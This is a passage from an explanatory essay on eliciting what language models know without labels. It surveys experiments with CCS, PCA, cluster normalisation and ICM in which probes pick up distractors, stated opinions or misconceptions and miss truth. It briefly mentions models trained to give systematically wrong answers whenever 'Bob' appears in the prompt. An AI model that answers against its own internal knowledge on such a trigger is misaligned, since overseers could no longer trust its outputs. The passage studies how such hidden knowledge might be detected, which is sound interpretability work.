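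The proof requires a small correction to the confidence loss. The original term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. A probe that gives 0.95 and 0.15 has a confidence loss of 0.0225, while its mirror image, which gives 0.05 and 0.85, has a loss of 0.0025. Farquhar and colleagues instead take the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.05 for both probes. The original asymmetry had no justification, so the correction does not weaken their argument.

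The theorems prove that these rival probes exist as mathematical functions. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the theorems do not prove that the kind of probe researchers use can express these functions, or that training would find them.

Whether a linear probe can express them depends on the activations. If "Yes" and "banana" each just added something to the activations, no linear probe could produce the pattern in the table, because the word would raise or lower the probe's score equally for both texts of a pair. The model itself would have to encode the combination of word and answer. The number of texts also matters, because researchers often have fewer texts than there are activations in a layer, as Schouten and Bloem (2025) note in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*. A linear probe can then usually fit almost any set of answers to the training questions, but it would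 typically do no better than chance on new ones. The probes that Burns and colleagues trained did better than chance on new questions and new tasks, so they had not fitted an arbitrary pattern.

The serious rivals are therefore properties that the model encodes and uses in its own computation. In *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, Huben calls a probe truth-like if it gives a statement and its negation probabilities of p and 1 − p. By that definition, every set of answers in the first theorem is truth-like. If the term is limited to properties a model encodes, the theorems show only that the loss cannot distinguish truth from other truth-like features, and experiments would have to determine how many of those there are.

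### Missing, tied and outranked

A researcher who gets a low loss but the wrong feature could be in any of three situations. The researcher can't tell which one from the loss, and each needs a different remedy.

Truth may be missing from the candidates. The model may not have learned the answers, or it may have learned them without computing whether the particular text in its input is true. It may also encode truth in another layer, or in a form that no linear probe can read. In any of these cases the candidates are a bad lot in the strict sense, so improving the loss would not help. Where people know the answers, they can check whether truth is among the candidates by training a probe with labels. *Representation in large language models* argues that the failure of every attempted probe is strong but not conclusive evidence that the activations contain neither the property nor anything that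 correlates with it.

Success is harder to interpret, because the probe may have learned a correlate of truth. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports that Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann suspected this when probes that had classified plain statements well did badly on negated ones. A probe's success on easy questions also does not show that the model's activations contain answers to the harder questions that label-free methods are meant for.

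Truth may also score the same as another feature, as in the banana table. The random starting weights then determine which one training finds. Schouten and Bloem trained probes from 30 random starts on each of nine datasets. On simple comparisons, the probes reached 100 per cent accuracy every time when they read the activations at the answer word. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, their accuracy averaged 71 per cent, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

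Researchers have also replaced the search with a calculation that needs no random start. It scores each direction by how closely the activations for the two texts in a contrast pair cancel out along it, relative to how much the activations vary along it. On the datasets where the original search was unreliable, the scores indicated that the contrast pairs had failed to isolate a single feature. The scores can therefore warn of a tie, but they do not identify which of the tied features is truth. That would require another rule that holds for truth but not for the other features, or pairs of texts in which the other features do not vary.

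Finally, the activations may represent truth, but the search may pick a more prominent feature instead. Suppose true texts have a normalised score of 1 and false ones −1, while another feature gives the two texts in each pair scores of 3 and −3. With a weight of 1, a probe for truth assigns the two texts probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27, for a loss of about 0.07. A probe for the other feature, with the same weight, assigns about 0.95 and 0.05, for a loss of about 0.002. Both probes are perfectly consistent. Tripling the truth probe's weight would give it the same loss as the other probe, but training tends to reach a low loss sooner along the direction where the activations are farther apart.

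Schouten and Bloem tested this by removing each half of the loss in turn, using five datasets on which the full method did well, with an average accuracy of about 96 per cent. The confidence loss alone reached about 94 per cent, but the consistency loss alone reached only about 65. The confidence loss was meant to rule out the probe that always answers 0.5, but they found that ruling it out in other ways did not restore the accuracy. They showed that the confidence loss draws the probe towards directions in which the activations vary most.

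Other evidence supports this. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) reports that several different loss functions reach high accuracy, and attributes the method's success to the contrast pairs. Burns and colleagues also tried taking the direction in which the two texts of a pair differ most, without any consistency rule. This scored 70.1 per cent, compared with 71.2 for the full method. They took the result as a sign that truth is a prominent feature in language models, but we would equally expect it if the method finds whatever feature is most prominent, and truth happened to be that feature in their datasets.

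On the second reading, the method must assume more than the existence of a direction for truth. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) states that label-free probes assume the wanted feature is the *most* prominent difference between the paired texts. Farquhar and colleagues found that label-free methods did no better than chance with one model on a task of classifying texts by topic, although a probe trained with labels could solve it. The feature was present, but apparently it was not the most prominent difference. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues found that most methods they tried sorted political statements by their leaning even when the prompt was about accuracy.

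A better ranking can help when truth is among the candidate features but ranks below another, though not when it is missing from them. Researchers could also keep the runners-up and choose among them afterwards.

### Burns's plan for singling out the model's belief

In December 2022 Collin Burns proposed roughly this. He expected a future model trained on human text to represent both what a human would say and what is true, so the search might find the first rather than the second. He thought researchers could deal with this problem if four hypotheses held.

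1. The model consistently represents only a few truth-like features.
2. Researchers can find all of them, for example by repeatedly searching for another feature that has a low loss and does not correlate with those they already have.
3. One of them is whether the text is actually true, as far as the model can tell.
4. Further label-free tests can supply the few bits of information that single this one out.

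A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so 3 bits are enough to pick one of 8 features, and 10 bits are enough to pick one of 1,024. Burns guessed that one to three bits would remain, and thought even ten would not be much worse.

The first three hypotheses together imply van Fraassen's missing premise, that the candidate set contains the truth. If the third is true, the model's belief is among its truth-like features. If the second is true, that belief gets onto the researchers' list, and if the first is true, the list is short enough to complete. Only the fourth is about choosing from the set. If each of the first three has a probability of 0.8, given the ones before it, the chance that the list contains the model's belief is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. When the list does contain it, the final choice would have to be right about 98 per cent of the time for the winner to be more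 likely than not the model's belief.

Burns defended the third hypothesis with a thought experiment. If a very capable model reads a series of hard questions with correct answers, it should predict that the next answer will be correct too, even if no human knows it. To do so, it must track whether answers are true, much as a model tracks whether a review is favourable to help predict the next sentence. Burns was 75 to 80 per cent confident that future models would represent truth about as simply as current ones represent features that correlate with it, or that researchers could easily make them do so. But human writing contains few correct answers to questions that no human can answer, so in ordinary training a model may do just as well by representing what the most reliable authors would say. Burns agreed that this was likely in many settings, but thought that a suitable prompt or a change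 in training could make truth the more useful feature.

The search procedure in the second hypothesis also has a problem. Suppose researchers first find the feature for what a human would say, and the model's belief agrees with it on 95 per cent of a balanced set of questions. The correlation between the two is then 0.9. A search that accepted only features uncorrelated with the first would therefore miss the belief feature. The researchers could restrict the measurement to questions where humans and the model are likely to disagree, but they would have to guess which questions those are.

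Farquhar and colleagues mainly dispute the first hypothesis. They argue that a model predicts internet text better if it represents the beliefs of political groups, cultures, famous people and believers in various superstitions. Models can represent a large number of features, so they probably have many truth-like ones. Adding more consistency rules to the loss would not remove these features, because other people's beliefs largely obey those rules too.

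Burns had said "consistently" to exclude most such features. A model would rarely benefit from working out whether, say, Bill Gates would agree with a random statement, unless the prompt asked about him. This is plausible for sums and capital cities, but less so for politics or medicine, where knowing who is speaking helps to predict the next words. The number of truth-like features therefore depends partly on which questions researchers use. This is a problem for label-free methods, because people want them for difficult, contested questions, which are also the ones on which groups of people disagree.

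One critic of Burns's plan suggested that the number of consistent features could be astronomical. Suppose a model encodes 30 groups of facts, such as those about climate, taxation or medieval history, each along its own direction. A probe can read each group the right way round or reversed and be perfectly consistent either way, because reversing a group swaps every statement with its negation. That gives 2³⁰ features, or more than a billion. The model doesn't need to store all these combinations, because a probe can form them from the 30 stored directions. This answers another critic's reply that a model has too few parameters to store exponentially many features.

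The example undermines Burns's expectation that only a few candidates would remain, but 30 bits would still identify the right combination. Each group of facts would need its own evidence about whether the model believes those facts or their negations.

For the last step, separating the model's belief from what a human would say, Burns suggested using questions that only a superhuman model could answer. On these, the feature for what a human would say should give a probability near 50 per cent, while the model's own belief should be confident. Someone objected that people are often confident and wrong, for example when they have been deceived. Burns answered that researchers could pick questions on which they know that people have no opinion. That separates the model's belief from ordinary human opinion, but not from a feature for what a confident crank or a fictional oracle would say, which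 might be just as confident about questions nobody can answer. The test would then select confident features without showing which one is the model's own belief.

Paul Christiano, who had described the camera problem with two others, thought the core question was how simply a model represents truth. If truth is a single direction, answering honestly is much simpler than working out which answer would look true to people, and methods biased toward simple rules should find the honest rule with or without labels. If the representation is complicated, label-free methods will probably fail as well. He thought truth would more likely than not remain simple to read off, at least for some time after models surpassed humans. But he did not consider the CCS results strong evidence of this, because a model's activations naturally contain something close to the answer it is about to give, so it was unsurprising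 that CCS matched or slightly beat the model's own answers.

Christiano's view uses simplicity both to choose the candidates and to rank them. Restricting the search to linear probes excludes rivals that take an elaborate calculation to read, but it would also exclude truth if the model does not represent truth linearly. This is a better use of simplicity than some in the philosophy of science, because researchers can measure how complicated a probe has to be. But simplicity cannot separate truth from an equally simple feature. Christiano expected that once researchers had a very simple representation of truth, stricter consistency checks would remove other truth-like features. Those checks would probably remove careless or contradictory opinions. It is less clear that they would remove a model's representation of what a careful chemist believed in 1770. That representation might be a single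 direction and logically consistent, even though it includes the false theory of phlogiston.

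## Experiments in which the search finds something other than the truth

A feature for what a chemist believed in 1770 is a hypothetical rival to truth. Farquhar and colleagues created real rivals by altering the texts that models read, then checked which feature the label-free methods found. Their main model was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They also used T5-11B, a smaller model, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of it trained further to follow instructions. All three date from 2022 or earlier.

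They compared CCS with two simpler methods. Principal component analysis (PCA), which Burns and colleagues had also tried, finds the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. K-means sorts those differences into two clusters. Neither method has an explicit consistency rule. They also tested a probe trained with labels and an untrained probe with random weights. They ran every method with 50 random seeds, which for CCS means 50 different sets of starting weights. They reported all the results, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the probe with the lowest loss.

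### Random words and Alice's opinions

The first experiment used film reviews from the IMDb dataset. In each contrast pair, the review was labelled positive in one text and negative in the other. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the other half. The label-free methods classified Chinchilla's activations by sentiment with high accuracy on the unaltered reviews, but their accuracy fell to chance, 50 per cent, when the words were added. PCA and k-means then sorted the reviews mostly by the added word, and many of the 50 CCS probes did so with 100 per cent accuracy.

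Sentiment was still visible in the activations, so the candidate set was not a bad lot. When the researchers plotted the activations along their three main directions, the reviews grouped clearly by word and less clearly by sentiment. The search picked the more prominent feature instead of the correct one. The labelled probe's accuracy is weaker evidence that the correct answer was available, because the researchers measured it on the probe's training texts. But Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, repeated the experiment with a newer model, Mistral-7B, and kept 30 per cent of the data for testing. Their labelled probe reached 94 per cent accuracy, while CCS averaged 53 per cent.

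In another dataset, DBpedia, the task is to choose which of two topics a short text is about. The correct answer was more prominent than the added word in Chinchilla's activations, and PCA and k-means did well. CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. The label-free methods therefore found the truth when it was the most prominent feature, but a researcher without labels would not know when that was the case.

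"Banana" is an artificial distraction, so Farquhar and colleagues next added an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everybody copies. For each review, it gave her opinion, which the researchers had chosen at random, and then asked what "you" think. With Chinchilla, the label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but could hardly predict the review's sentiment. CCS's results no longer varied much between seeds. The sentiment was still visible as a smaller division within the groups, so the methods had again found a more prominent feature instead. One mention of Alice's opinion was enough with Chinchilla and T5-11B, but the researchers had to repeat it several times to get a similarly clear result with T5-FLAN-XXL.

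The probes may have found what the model takes Alice to believe, but Farquhar and colleagues point out another explanation that fits equally well. Each text contains the word "positive" or "negative" once in Alice's opinion and once in the proposed answer, and the probes may detect only whether the two words match. Researchers who know that a probe has missed the truth can therefore still be wrong about what it has found.

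In the third experiment, the model had to infer Alice's opinion from examples. Half of the DBpedia texts were about companies and the rest were about 13 other topics. The examples in the prompt showed Alice, an anti-capitalist, answering correctly except when the topic was a company. The prompt then presented a new text without her answer. On the company texts, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave the answer Alice would give, and most of the others gave the correct one. The probes did relatively well on the other topics, so the company results were not due to a general failure. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, so CCS did not clearly favor either answer. PCA and k-means were less affected by Alice's answers in the prompt and usually gave the correct topic.

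This result is weaker evidence against CCS than it seems. Each text in a contrast pair ends with the claim that Alice *says* choice 1 or choice 2. If Alice always avoids the company option, then when that option is correct, the text in which she gives the wrong topic is accurate, and a probe that tracked the truth of the whole text would match her answer. The stated-opinion prompt is similarly ambiguous, because anyone who copies Alice would truthfully report agreeing with her. A researcher would still need to know which claim a probe was tracking, but following Alice is not clearly a failure to find truth.

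Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result on company texts with three smaller models. None of their CCS probes for Mistral-7B tracked Alice's opinion, and PCA gave the correct answer on every company text. The models' own answers did track her opinion. When the prompt described her bias, accuracy on company texts fell from 96 to 39 per cent for Mistral-7B and from 97 to 17 per cent for Llama-3-8B. The probes recovered the topic while the model's output was wrong, as Burns and colleagues had designed CCS to do. Laurito and colleagues suspect that the difference in model size explains the conflicting results, because a 70-billion-parameter model may represent Alice's bias more prominently. If so, the problem could get worse as models grow, but Chinchilla and Mistral-7B also differ in other ways.

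### Ordinary changes of wording

In the fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared three prompts that a researcher might naturally choose, without inserting a rival feature. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. The default prompt asked whether an answer was true. The literal prompt added instructions to interpret the question literally and avoid common myths. The last prompt attributed the same instructions to a Professor Smith. With Chinchilla, accuracy was poor under the default prompt and better under the other two, especially for PCA and k-means. Farquhar and colleagues argue that if these methods detected knowledge, an instruction to interpret questions literally should not matter.

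One could reply that the instructions change what the model computes. A model predicting a careless speaker's answers may never compute whether an answer is a myth, in which case the truth would be missing from the candidates under the default prompt. The plots for Chinchilla fit this explanation, since they showed no grouping by truth under that prompt, but they would look the same if other features hid a weaker truth feature.

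The replication by Laurito and colleagues helps distinguish these explanations, at least for Mistral-7B. Because they considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous, they used the CommonClaim dataset instead. A probe trained on labels reached 81 per cent accuracy with all three prompts, while CCS reached 66 per cent with the default prompt, 73 with the literal prompt and 76 with the professor prompt. The answers were therefore about equally available each time, and the wording apparently changed how easily a label-free method could find them.

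Without labels, nobody can tell which wording works best. The same is true of other choices that researchers still use labels to make. For example, Canavan and colleagues (2026) read activations from the layer where CCS did best on a set of school maths problems, and used known answers to decide which end of each direction meant "true".

### What the consistency rule contributes

In the fifth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tested whether CCS benefits from its consistency rule by comparing its predictions with PCA's, question by question. Two methods that were each 80 per cent accurate and made independent mistakes would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent, of the questions. In every case examined, CCS and PCA agreed more often than such a calculation predicts. This result is evidence about the ranking rather than an example of a missing, tied or outranked truth, and it suggests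 that CCS largely ranks features by prominence. Some extra agreement is unsurprising, though, because methods that track the right answer tend to fail on the same hard questions.

Scott Emmons had already made the same point in 2023, using Burns and colleagues' published results. As Farquhar and colleagues report, he noted that PCA, an ordinary method for finding variation, was roughly 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS. He concluded that CCS's success comes mostly from the contrast pairs, which turn each question into two texts that differ in truth and little else.

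It does not follow that consistency is irrelevant, because PCA on contrast pairs rewards it too. Laurito and colleagues set out the reason. Let x be the score of the "Yes" text along some direction and y the score of the "No" text. Normalisation makes the average of each score zero, so

variance of (x − y) = average of x² + average of y² − 2 × average of (x × y)

The first two terms are large when scores are far from zero, as the confidence loss requires. The last term adds to the variance when the two scores have opposite signs, as the consistency loss requires. A pair with scores of 3 and −3 contributes 9 + 9 + 18 = 36, while a pair with 3 and 3 contributes nothing. A pair with scores of 1 and −1 is also consistent but contributes only 4, so PCA, like CCS, favours the more prominent of two consistent features.

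Schouten and Bloem found conditions in which PCA is much worse than CCS. They tested both on Llama-2-7b (2023), reading the activations either at the answer word or at the full stop after it. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the CCS figures are medians over random starts.

| Dataset | CCS, answer word | PCA, answer word | CCS, full stop | PCA, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 92 | 56 |
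| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities | 99 | 99 | 98 | 51 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 94 | 93 | 53 |
| IMDb reviews | 87 | 87 | 88 | 87 |

At the answer word, PCA did as well as CCS, as one would expect from Emmons's point. At the full stop, PCA dropped to about chance on three of the five datasets. On those three, the most variable difference between the paired texts was apparently something other than truth, and CCS avoided it. Their calculation that measures consistency relative to variation did as well as CCS on all three, scoring between 93 and 99 per cent. So the consistency rule helps when truth isn't the most prominent difference, at least on simple statements, but even for these the result does not establish that truth is the only consistent feature.

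Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) challenge that stronger claim in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They tested CCS and a probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained with labels, and found that both methods fail to generalise "in very basic ways". According to Farquhar and colleagues, CCS sometimes learned features uncorrelated with truth, and Levinstein and Herrmann argued that the consistency properties of knowledge cannot guarantee that a method has identified truth. They also argued that the methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models have beliefs.

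Negated sentences show that labels can also mislead. A probe trained only on statements like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" might learn whether the two places go together. It would then give "Paris is not in France" a high score too. Labels for affirmative sentences alone would not rule out this feature, but the consistency rule would, because a statement and its negation get the same score. Schouten and Bloem later gave a reason to expect such mix-ups when they replicated the finding that models encode truth together with polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated) in a shared set of directions.

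### Cluster normalisation

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distracting features before the search. They first had to explain how "Banana" could mislead a probe when it appears in both texts of a pair. They suggest that a model may encode a combination of features along its own direction. For example, a feature might be 1 when a text contains exactly one of "positive" and "Banana", and 0 otherwise. The table shows what normalisation does to this feature.

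| Text | Feature | Average for that label | After ordinary normalisation | After normalising each word's texts separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "positive", Banana | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| "negative", Banana | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "positive", Shed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "negative", Shed | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

After ordinary normalisation, the two texts of each pair have opposite scores, so the feature meets the consistency rule and sorts the reviews by word. Normalising the "Banana" reviews and the "Shed" reviews separately removes this feature (last column). The truth feature remains because each group contains both positive and negative reviews.

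The method averages the two activations in each pair, which should cancel whatever makes one text true and the other false and leave what the texts have in common. A clustering algorithm then groups similar averages, and the researchers normalise each cluster separately before they train the probe. Because nobody has to identify the distracting feature first, the method can eliminate one that nobody has thought of, which partly answers the problem of unconceived rivals.

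On Mistral-7B with random words, cluster normalisation raised CCS's accuracy from 53 to 77 per cent and PCA's from 51 to 81, compared with 94 for the labelled probe. With Alice's stated opinion, it raised CCS's accuracy from 56 to 77 per cent but PCA's only from 68 to 69, compared with 85 for the labelled probe. It usually improved results on five other small models, although Phi-2 was an exception in the test with Alice's opinion. With the three prompts on CommonClaim, it changed accuracy by at most one percentage point, so it did not make the probes less sensitive to wording.

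Laurito and colleagues also say that cluster normalisation does not separate a model's own knowledge from knowledge it simulates. If the model represents what some person believes about a statement, that feature gives opposite scores to the statement and its negation. It therefore cancels in the average, as truth does, and the clustering cannot detect it. The method could remove Alice's stated opinion because the sentence reporting it was the same in both texts. Cluster normalisation thus removes features that look like truth only after ordinary normalisation, but it leaves those that follow the same rules as truth.

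It can also remove truth by accident. If a cluster happened to contain only positive reviews, every "positive" text in it would be true, and subtracting their average would remove the difference that the probe needs. The researchers allowed clusters as small as five pairs. If each review is equally likely to be positive or negative, a cluster that size has a 1 in 16 chance (2 × 0.5⁵) of containing only one kind. The same problem affects a whole dataset when most questions have the same answer. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) confirmed this experimentally.

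### Counting truth-like features

Burns's plan to list the truth-like features and pick out the model's belief depends on how many such features there are. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) is the most direct attempt to count them. Roger used UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained to answer questions, and GPT-J, a model trained only to predict text. For each model, he kept the datasets on which a probe trained on labelled data was at least 90 per cent accurate.

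He trained a CCS probe, then another whose direction had to be at right angles to the first, and continued until he had 20 probes, all at right angles to one another. Their average accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, for example, it was 92 per cent for the first probe and 91 for the second. Combinations of these probes often work too. If each of the 20 can be either in or out of a combination, a researcher would need at least 20 bits of information to choose one, not the one to three that Burns expected.

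One of the developers of CCS replied that these probes might all be equivalent for practical purposes. Suppose 20 different activations are all 1 for every true text and −1 for every false text. A probe that reads any one of these activations classifies every text correctly, so it does not matter which of the 20 probes is chosen, even though they are at right angles to one another.

The accuracy figures support this reply for Roger's questions. Two probes that are 92 and 91 per cent accurate can disagree on at most 17 per cent of yes-or-no questions, because one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. Features as different as truth and Alice's opinion would disagree much more often. But Roger used questions that people can answer and the model gets right, and on these the model's belief and human opinion would nearly always match. His experiment therefore could not reveal the rival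 that worried Burns most.

Roger also removed a single direction from the activations, the one that runs from the average false text to the average true one. The accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes then fell to about 50 per cent. The CCS developer took this as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature. Another reader showed that the same drop occurs with artificial data that contains two separate predictive features, so the result is weak evidence for a single feature.

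Two of his other findings affect how much a low loss can establish. On new questions, a trained probe's loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is what it would get by answering 0.4 every time. Such probes often called both texts of a pair true, or both false, yet their answers were still mostly right. CCS had found useful information about truth, but on those questions its probes broke the consistency rule that was supposed to identify truth. He also found that probes with random weights averaged 75 per cent accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because researchers are allowed to reverse the answers of a probe that scores below 50. High accuracy on easy questions is therefore less impressive than a comparison with chance suggests.

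Models can hold more than one answer to the same question. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes could still recover the correct answer from the activations, and the models must also have computed the wrong answer, since they gave it. But because the models were deliberately trained to do this, the result does not show how many features for alternative answers a model has after ordinary training.

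The Alice experiments do not settle the matter either, because the researchers put Alice in the prompt, and Burns had set aside features that appear only when a prompt mentions a particular person. A better test of his expectation would use questions on which the possible features disagree, without mentioning anyone's opinion. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses two measures that would suit such a test. It compares probes from different tasks by the angle between their directions and by how well a probe trained on one task works on another. Roger's 20 probes are a reason to rely more on the second measure, because directions at right angles can still give the same answers.

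The political statements that Canavan and colleagues used come closer to such a test, because the rival feature, political leaning, did not depend on an invented character. But it is still only one rival, and Burns's plan could accommodate it if researchers knew to look for it and had some other way to tell it from truth.

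## Choosing the most coherent set of labels

Canavan and colleagues also tested methods other than probes on their political statements. Some label-free methods ignore the activations, have the model label every statement, and look for labels that fit together. The best-known is Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. ICM starts with a set of claims and a pretrained model, which has been trained only to predict text. It tries to label every claim True or False so that the labels are as coherent as possible according to the model. The candidates are therefore whole sets of labels instead of directions in the activations.

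### From eight random labels to a full set

Most of the score comes from mutual predictability. To measure it, the researchers hide one label, show the model all the other claims with their labels, and record the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. They repeat this for each claim and add up the logarithms of the probabilities. Then they subtract the number of contradictions:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

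The labels must follow rules against contradiction. Two different answers to a question cannot both be true, and if response A is better than response B, then B is not better than A. Without these rules, the search could label every claim True and still score well, because a model that has just read a hundred claims marked True gives a high probability to the next one being marked True.

The constant α sets the weight of predictability in the score, and Wen and colleagues start with it at 50. The published formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so each pair lowers the score by 2 points. Raising the probability of just one label from 0.60 to 0.63 adds 2.4 points, which more than offsets that penalty. As one would expect, maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so they added a separate repair step. The search runs as follows.

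1. Give random labels to eight claims and repair any contradictions among them.
2. Pick a claim, favouring unlabelled ones whose labels could contradict existing labels. The search can also pick a claim that already has a label, which allows it to correct earlier mistakes.
3. Give the claim the label that the model finds more probable after reading all the other labelled claims.
4. Repair contradictions. For each contradictory pair, try every consistent combination of labels and choose the one with the highest score.
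5. Keep the new set of labels if its score is higher than before. If the score has dropped by d, keep the new set anyway with probability e^(−d/T), where T, the "temperature", falls as the search proceeds.

The last step comes from simulated annealing, a standard technique for searching sets that are too large to check in full. Accepting some losses early on stops the search from settling too soon on a mediocre labelling. The temperature T starts at 10 and falls to about 1.5 after 300 steps. Suppose the model gives a new label a probability of 0.9, and adding it doesn't change how predictable the other labels are. Adding the label then lowers the score by about 5.3 points (50 × ln 0.9), so the search keeps it 59 per cent of the time at the start but only 3 per cent of the time after 300 steps. Late in the search, a new label usually has to make other labels more predictable to be kept.

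Starting with eight labels is a compromise. With none, the model had too little context to understand the task, and with random labels for every claim, the search often got stuck in a poor labelling. Deliberately making all eight wrong on TruthfulQA lowered accuracy only moderately, because the search can revise them.

For n claims there are 2ⁿ labellings, and the consistency rules exclude most of them. Four incompatible answers to one question have 16 possible labellings, of which 5 are consistent: one for each answer being true, and one in which all four are false. The correct labelling always remains, provided that every claim is either true or false and the rules are right. On such questions the candidate set is therefore never a bad lot in the strict sense, whereas Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) may have no correct linear probe to choose from. But the search cannot reach every labelling,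 because Step 3 proposes only the label to which the model assigns the higher probability. If the wrong label for a claim is more probable whatever the other labels are, the correct one can enter only as one of the eight random labels or through a repair.

### A misconception with a better score

Including the correct labelling among the candidates does not help if another labelling scores higher. Suppose the claims are two answers to a question about cracking knuckles and two to a question about goldfish. The figures in this example are invented.

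| | Correct labelling | Misconception labelling |
|---|---|---|
| "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" | False | True |
| "Cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis" | True | False |
| "Goldfish forget everything within seconds" | False | True |
| "Goldfish can remember things for months" | True | False |
| Contradictions | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual predictability | −2.0 | −1.6 |
| Score with α = 50 | −100 | −80 |

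The misconception scores higher, and changing α would not alter this because neither labelling contains a contradiction. This can happen because people who repeat one popular myth often repeat others. A model that has learned this pattern will give the goldfish myth a higher probability after reading a text that marks the knuckle myth as true. The true labelling is among the possible labellings but scores lower, so improving the search would make matters worse by finding the misconception more reliably.

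### Results on questions with known answers

Once they have a full set of labels, researchers can put the labelled claims in the model's prompt or fine-tune the model by training it further on them. They then test the model on new questions. Wen and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other tasks. In GSM8K, the model judges solutions to school maths problems. In Alpaca, it judges which of two chatbot responses is more helpful and harmless. In the author-gender task, it judges which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table gives accuracy in per cent for each source of labels, with CCS for comparison.

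| Task | ICM labels | Benchmark's own labels | Labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model | CCS probe, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Author's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 | – |

The researchers were sceptical of results so close to those from correct labels. They repeated the work on a copy of the data without labels, and one of them independently reproduced the findings with a different model and code.

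The 91 per cent score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, is weak evidence against the knuckle example. A benchmark can include only misconceptions that somebody has already corrected, and the model has probably read the corrections. If everybody still held a false belief, the benchmark would mark it as true.

On Alpaca, the ICM labels beat human labels, but each question's human label came from one person, while the test answers came from a majority of four people. The result is evidence that ICM is less erratic than a single annotator, but not that it is better than careful human judgement.

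The author-gender result is more impressive. ICM was right 80 per cent of the time, while five people who did the same task were right 60 per cent of the time. The correct answers came from what the bloggers had reported about themselves. ICM therefore found answers that human judges could not have supplied.

Wen and colleagues also used a faster variant of ICM to help train a chat assistant from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They used it to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels to score responses, and then trained the assistant to get high scores. They trained a second assistant in the same way with human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. A reward model built on the larger Claude 4 Opus gave the two assistants equal scores on average. The ICM assistant did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. Since the scoring model was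 also a Claude model, the comparison may partly measure agreement between related models.

With 5,000 pairs, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on ICM labels. On two difficult sets of test questions it was 66 per cent accurate, while most of the other reward models scored close to chance. The researchers acknowledge that label-free methods can bring out only what the pretrained model already represents.

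Later work casts doubt on how much of this success comes from the search for coherence. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried simpler methods on the same tasks. One method had the model label the claims without any examples, removed the contradictions, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting labels. This did almost as well as using correct labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, though not on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, showing the model a single randomly labelled example scored within one percentage point of showing it correctly labelled examples. If almost any method does well on a benchmark, a high score is weak evidence for any particular one.

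They also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the published code and the original settings, the accuracy of its Alpaca labels rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46 per cent before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Knowing when accuracy had peaked would have required the correct answers, which people who need a label-free method don't have.

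The TruthfulQA result may have benefited from a leak of the correct labels. As Shrivastava and colleagues describe it, the consistency rule for that dataset gave two answers to a question the same label exactly when they had the same *correct* label. In their example, the question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government, and all the answers are false. The search could therefore only mark them all true or all false. Marking them all true is implausible because they contradict one another, which leaves the correct labelling.

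Wen and colleagues found that the model did better on new questions with ICM's labels than with equally accurate labels whose mistakes were scattered at random. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) found the same using ICM on opinion surveys, where the coherent labels led by about eight percentage points. Coherent examples apparently make it easier for the model to work out which concept the labels express. This is useful if the concept is truth, but the model could learn a coherent misconception just as easily.

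### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues designed one test so that ICM would fail. They supposed that somebody prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and generated pairs of poems in which exactly one did. They asked only which poem was better. ICM labeled the sun poem as better no more often than chance.

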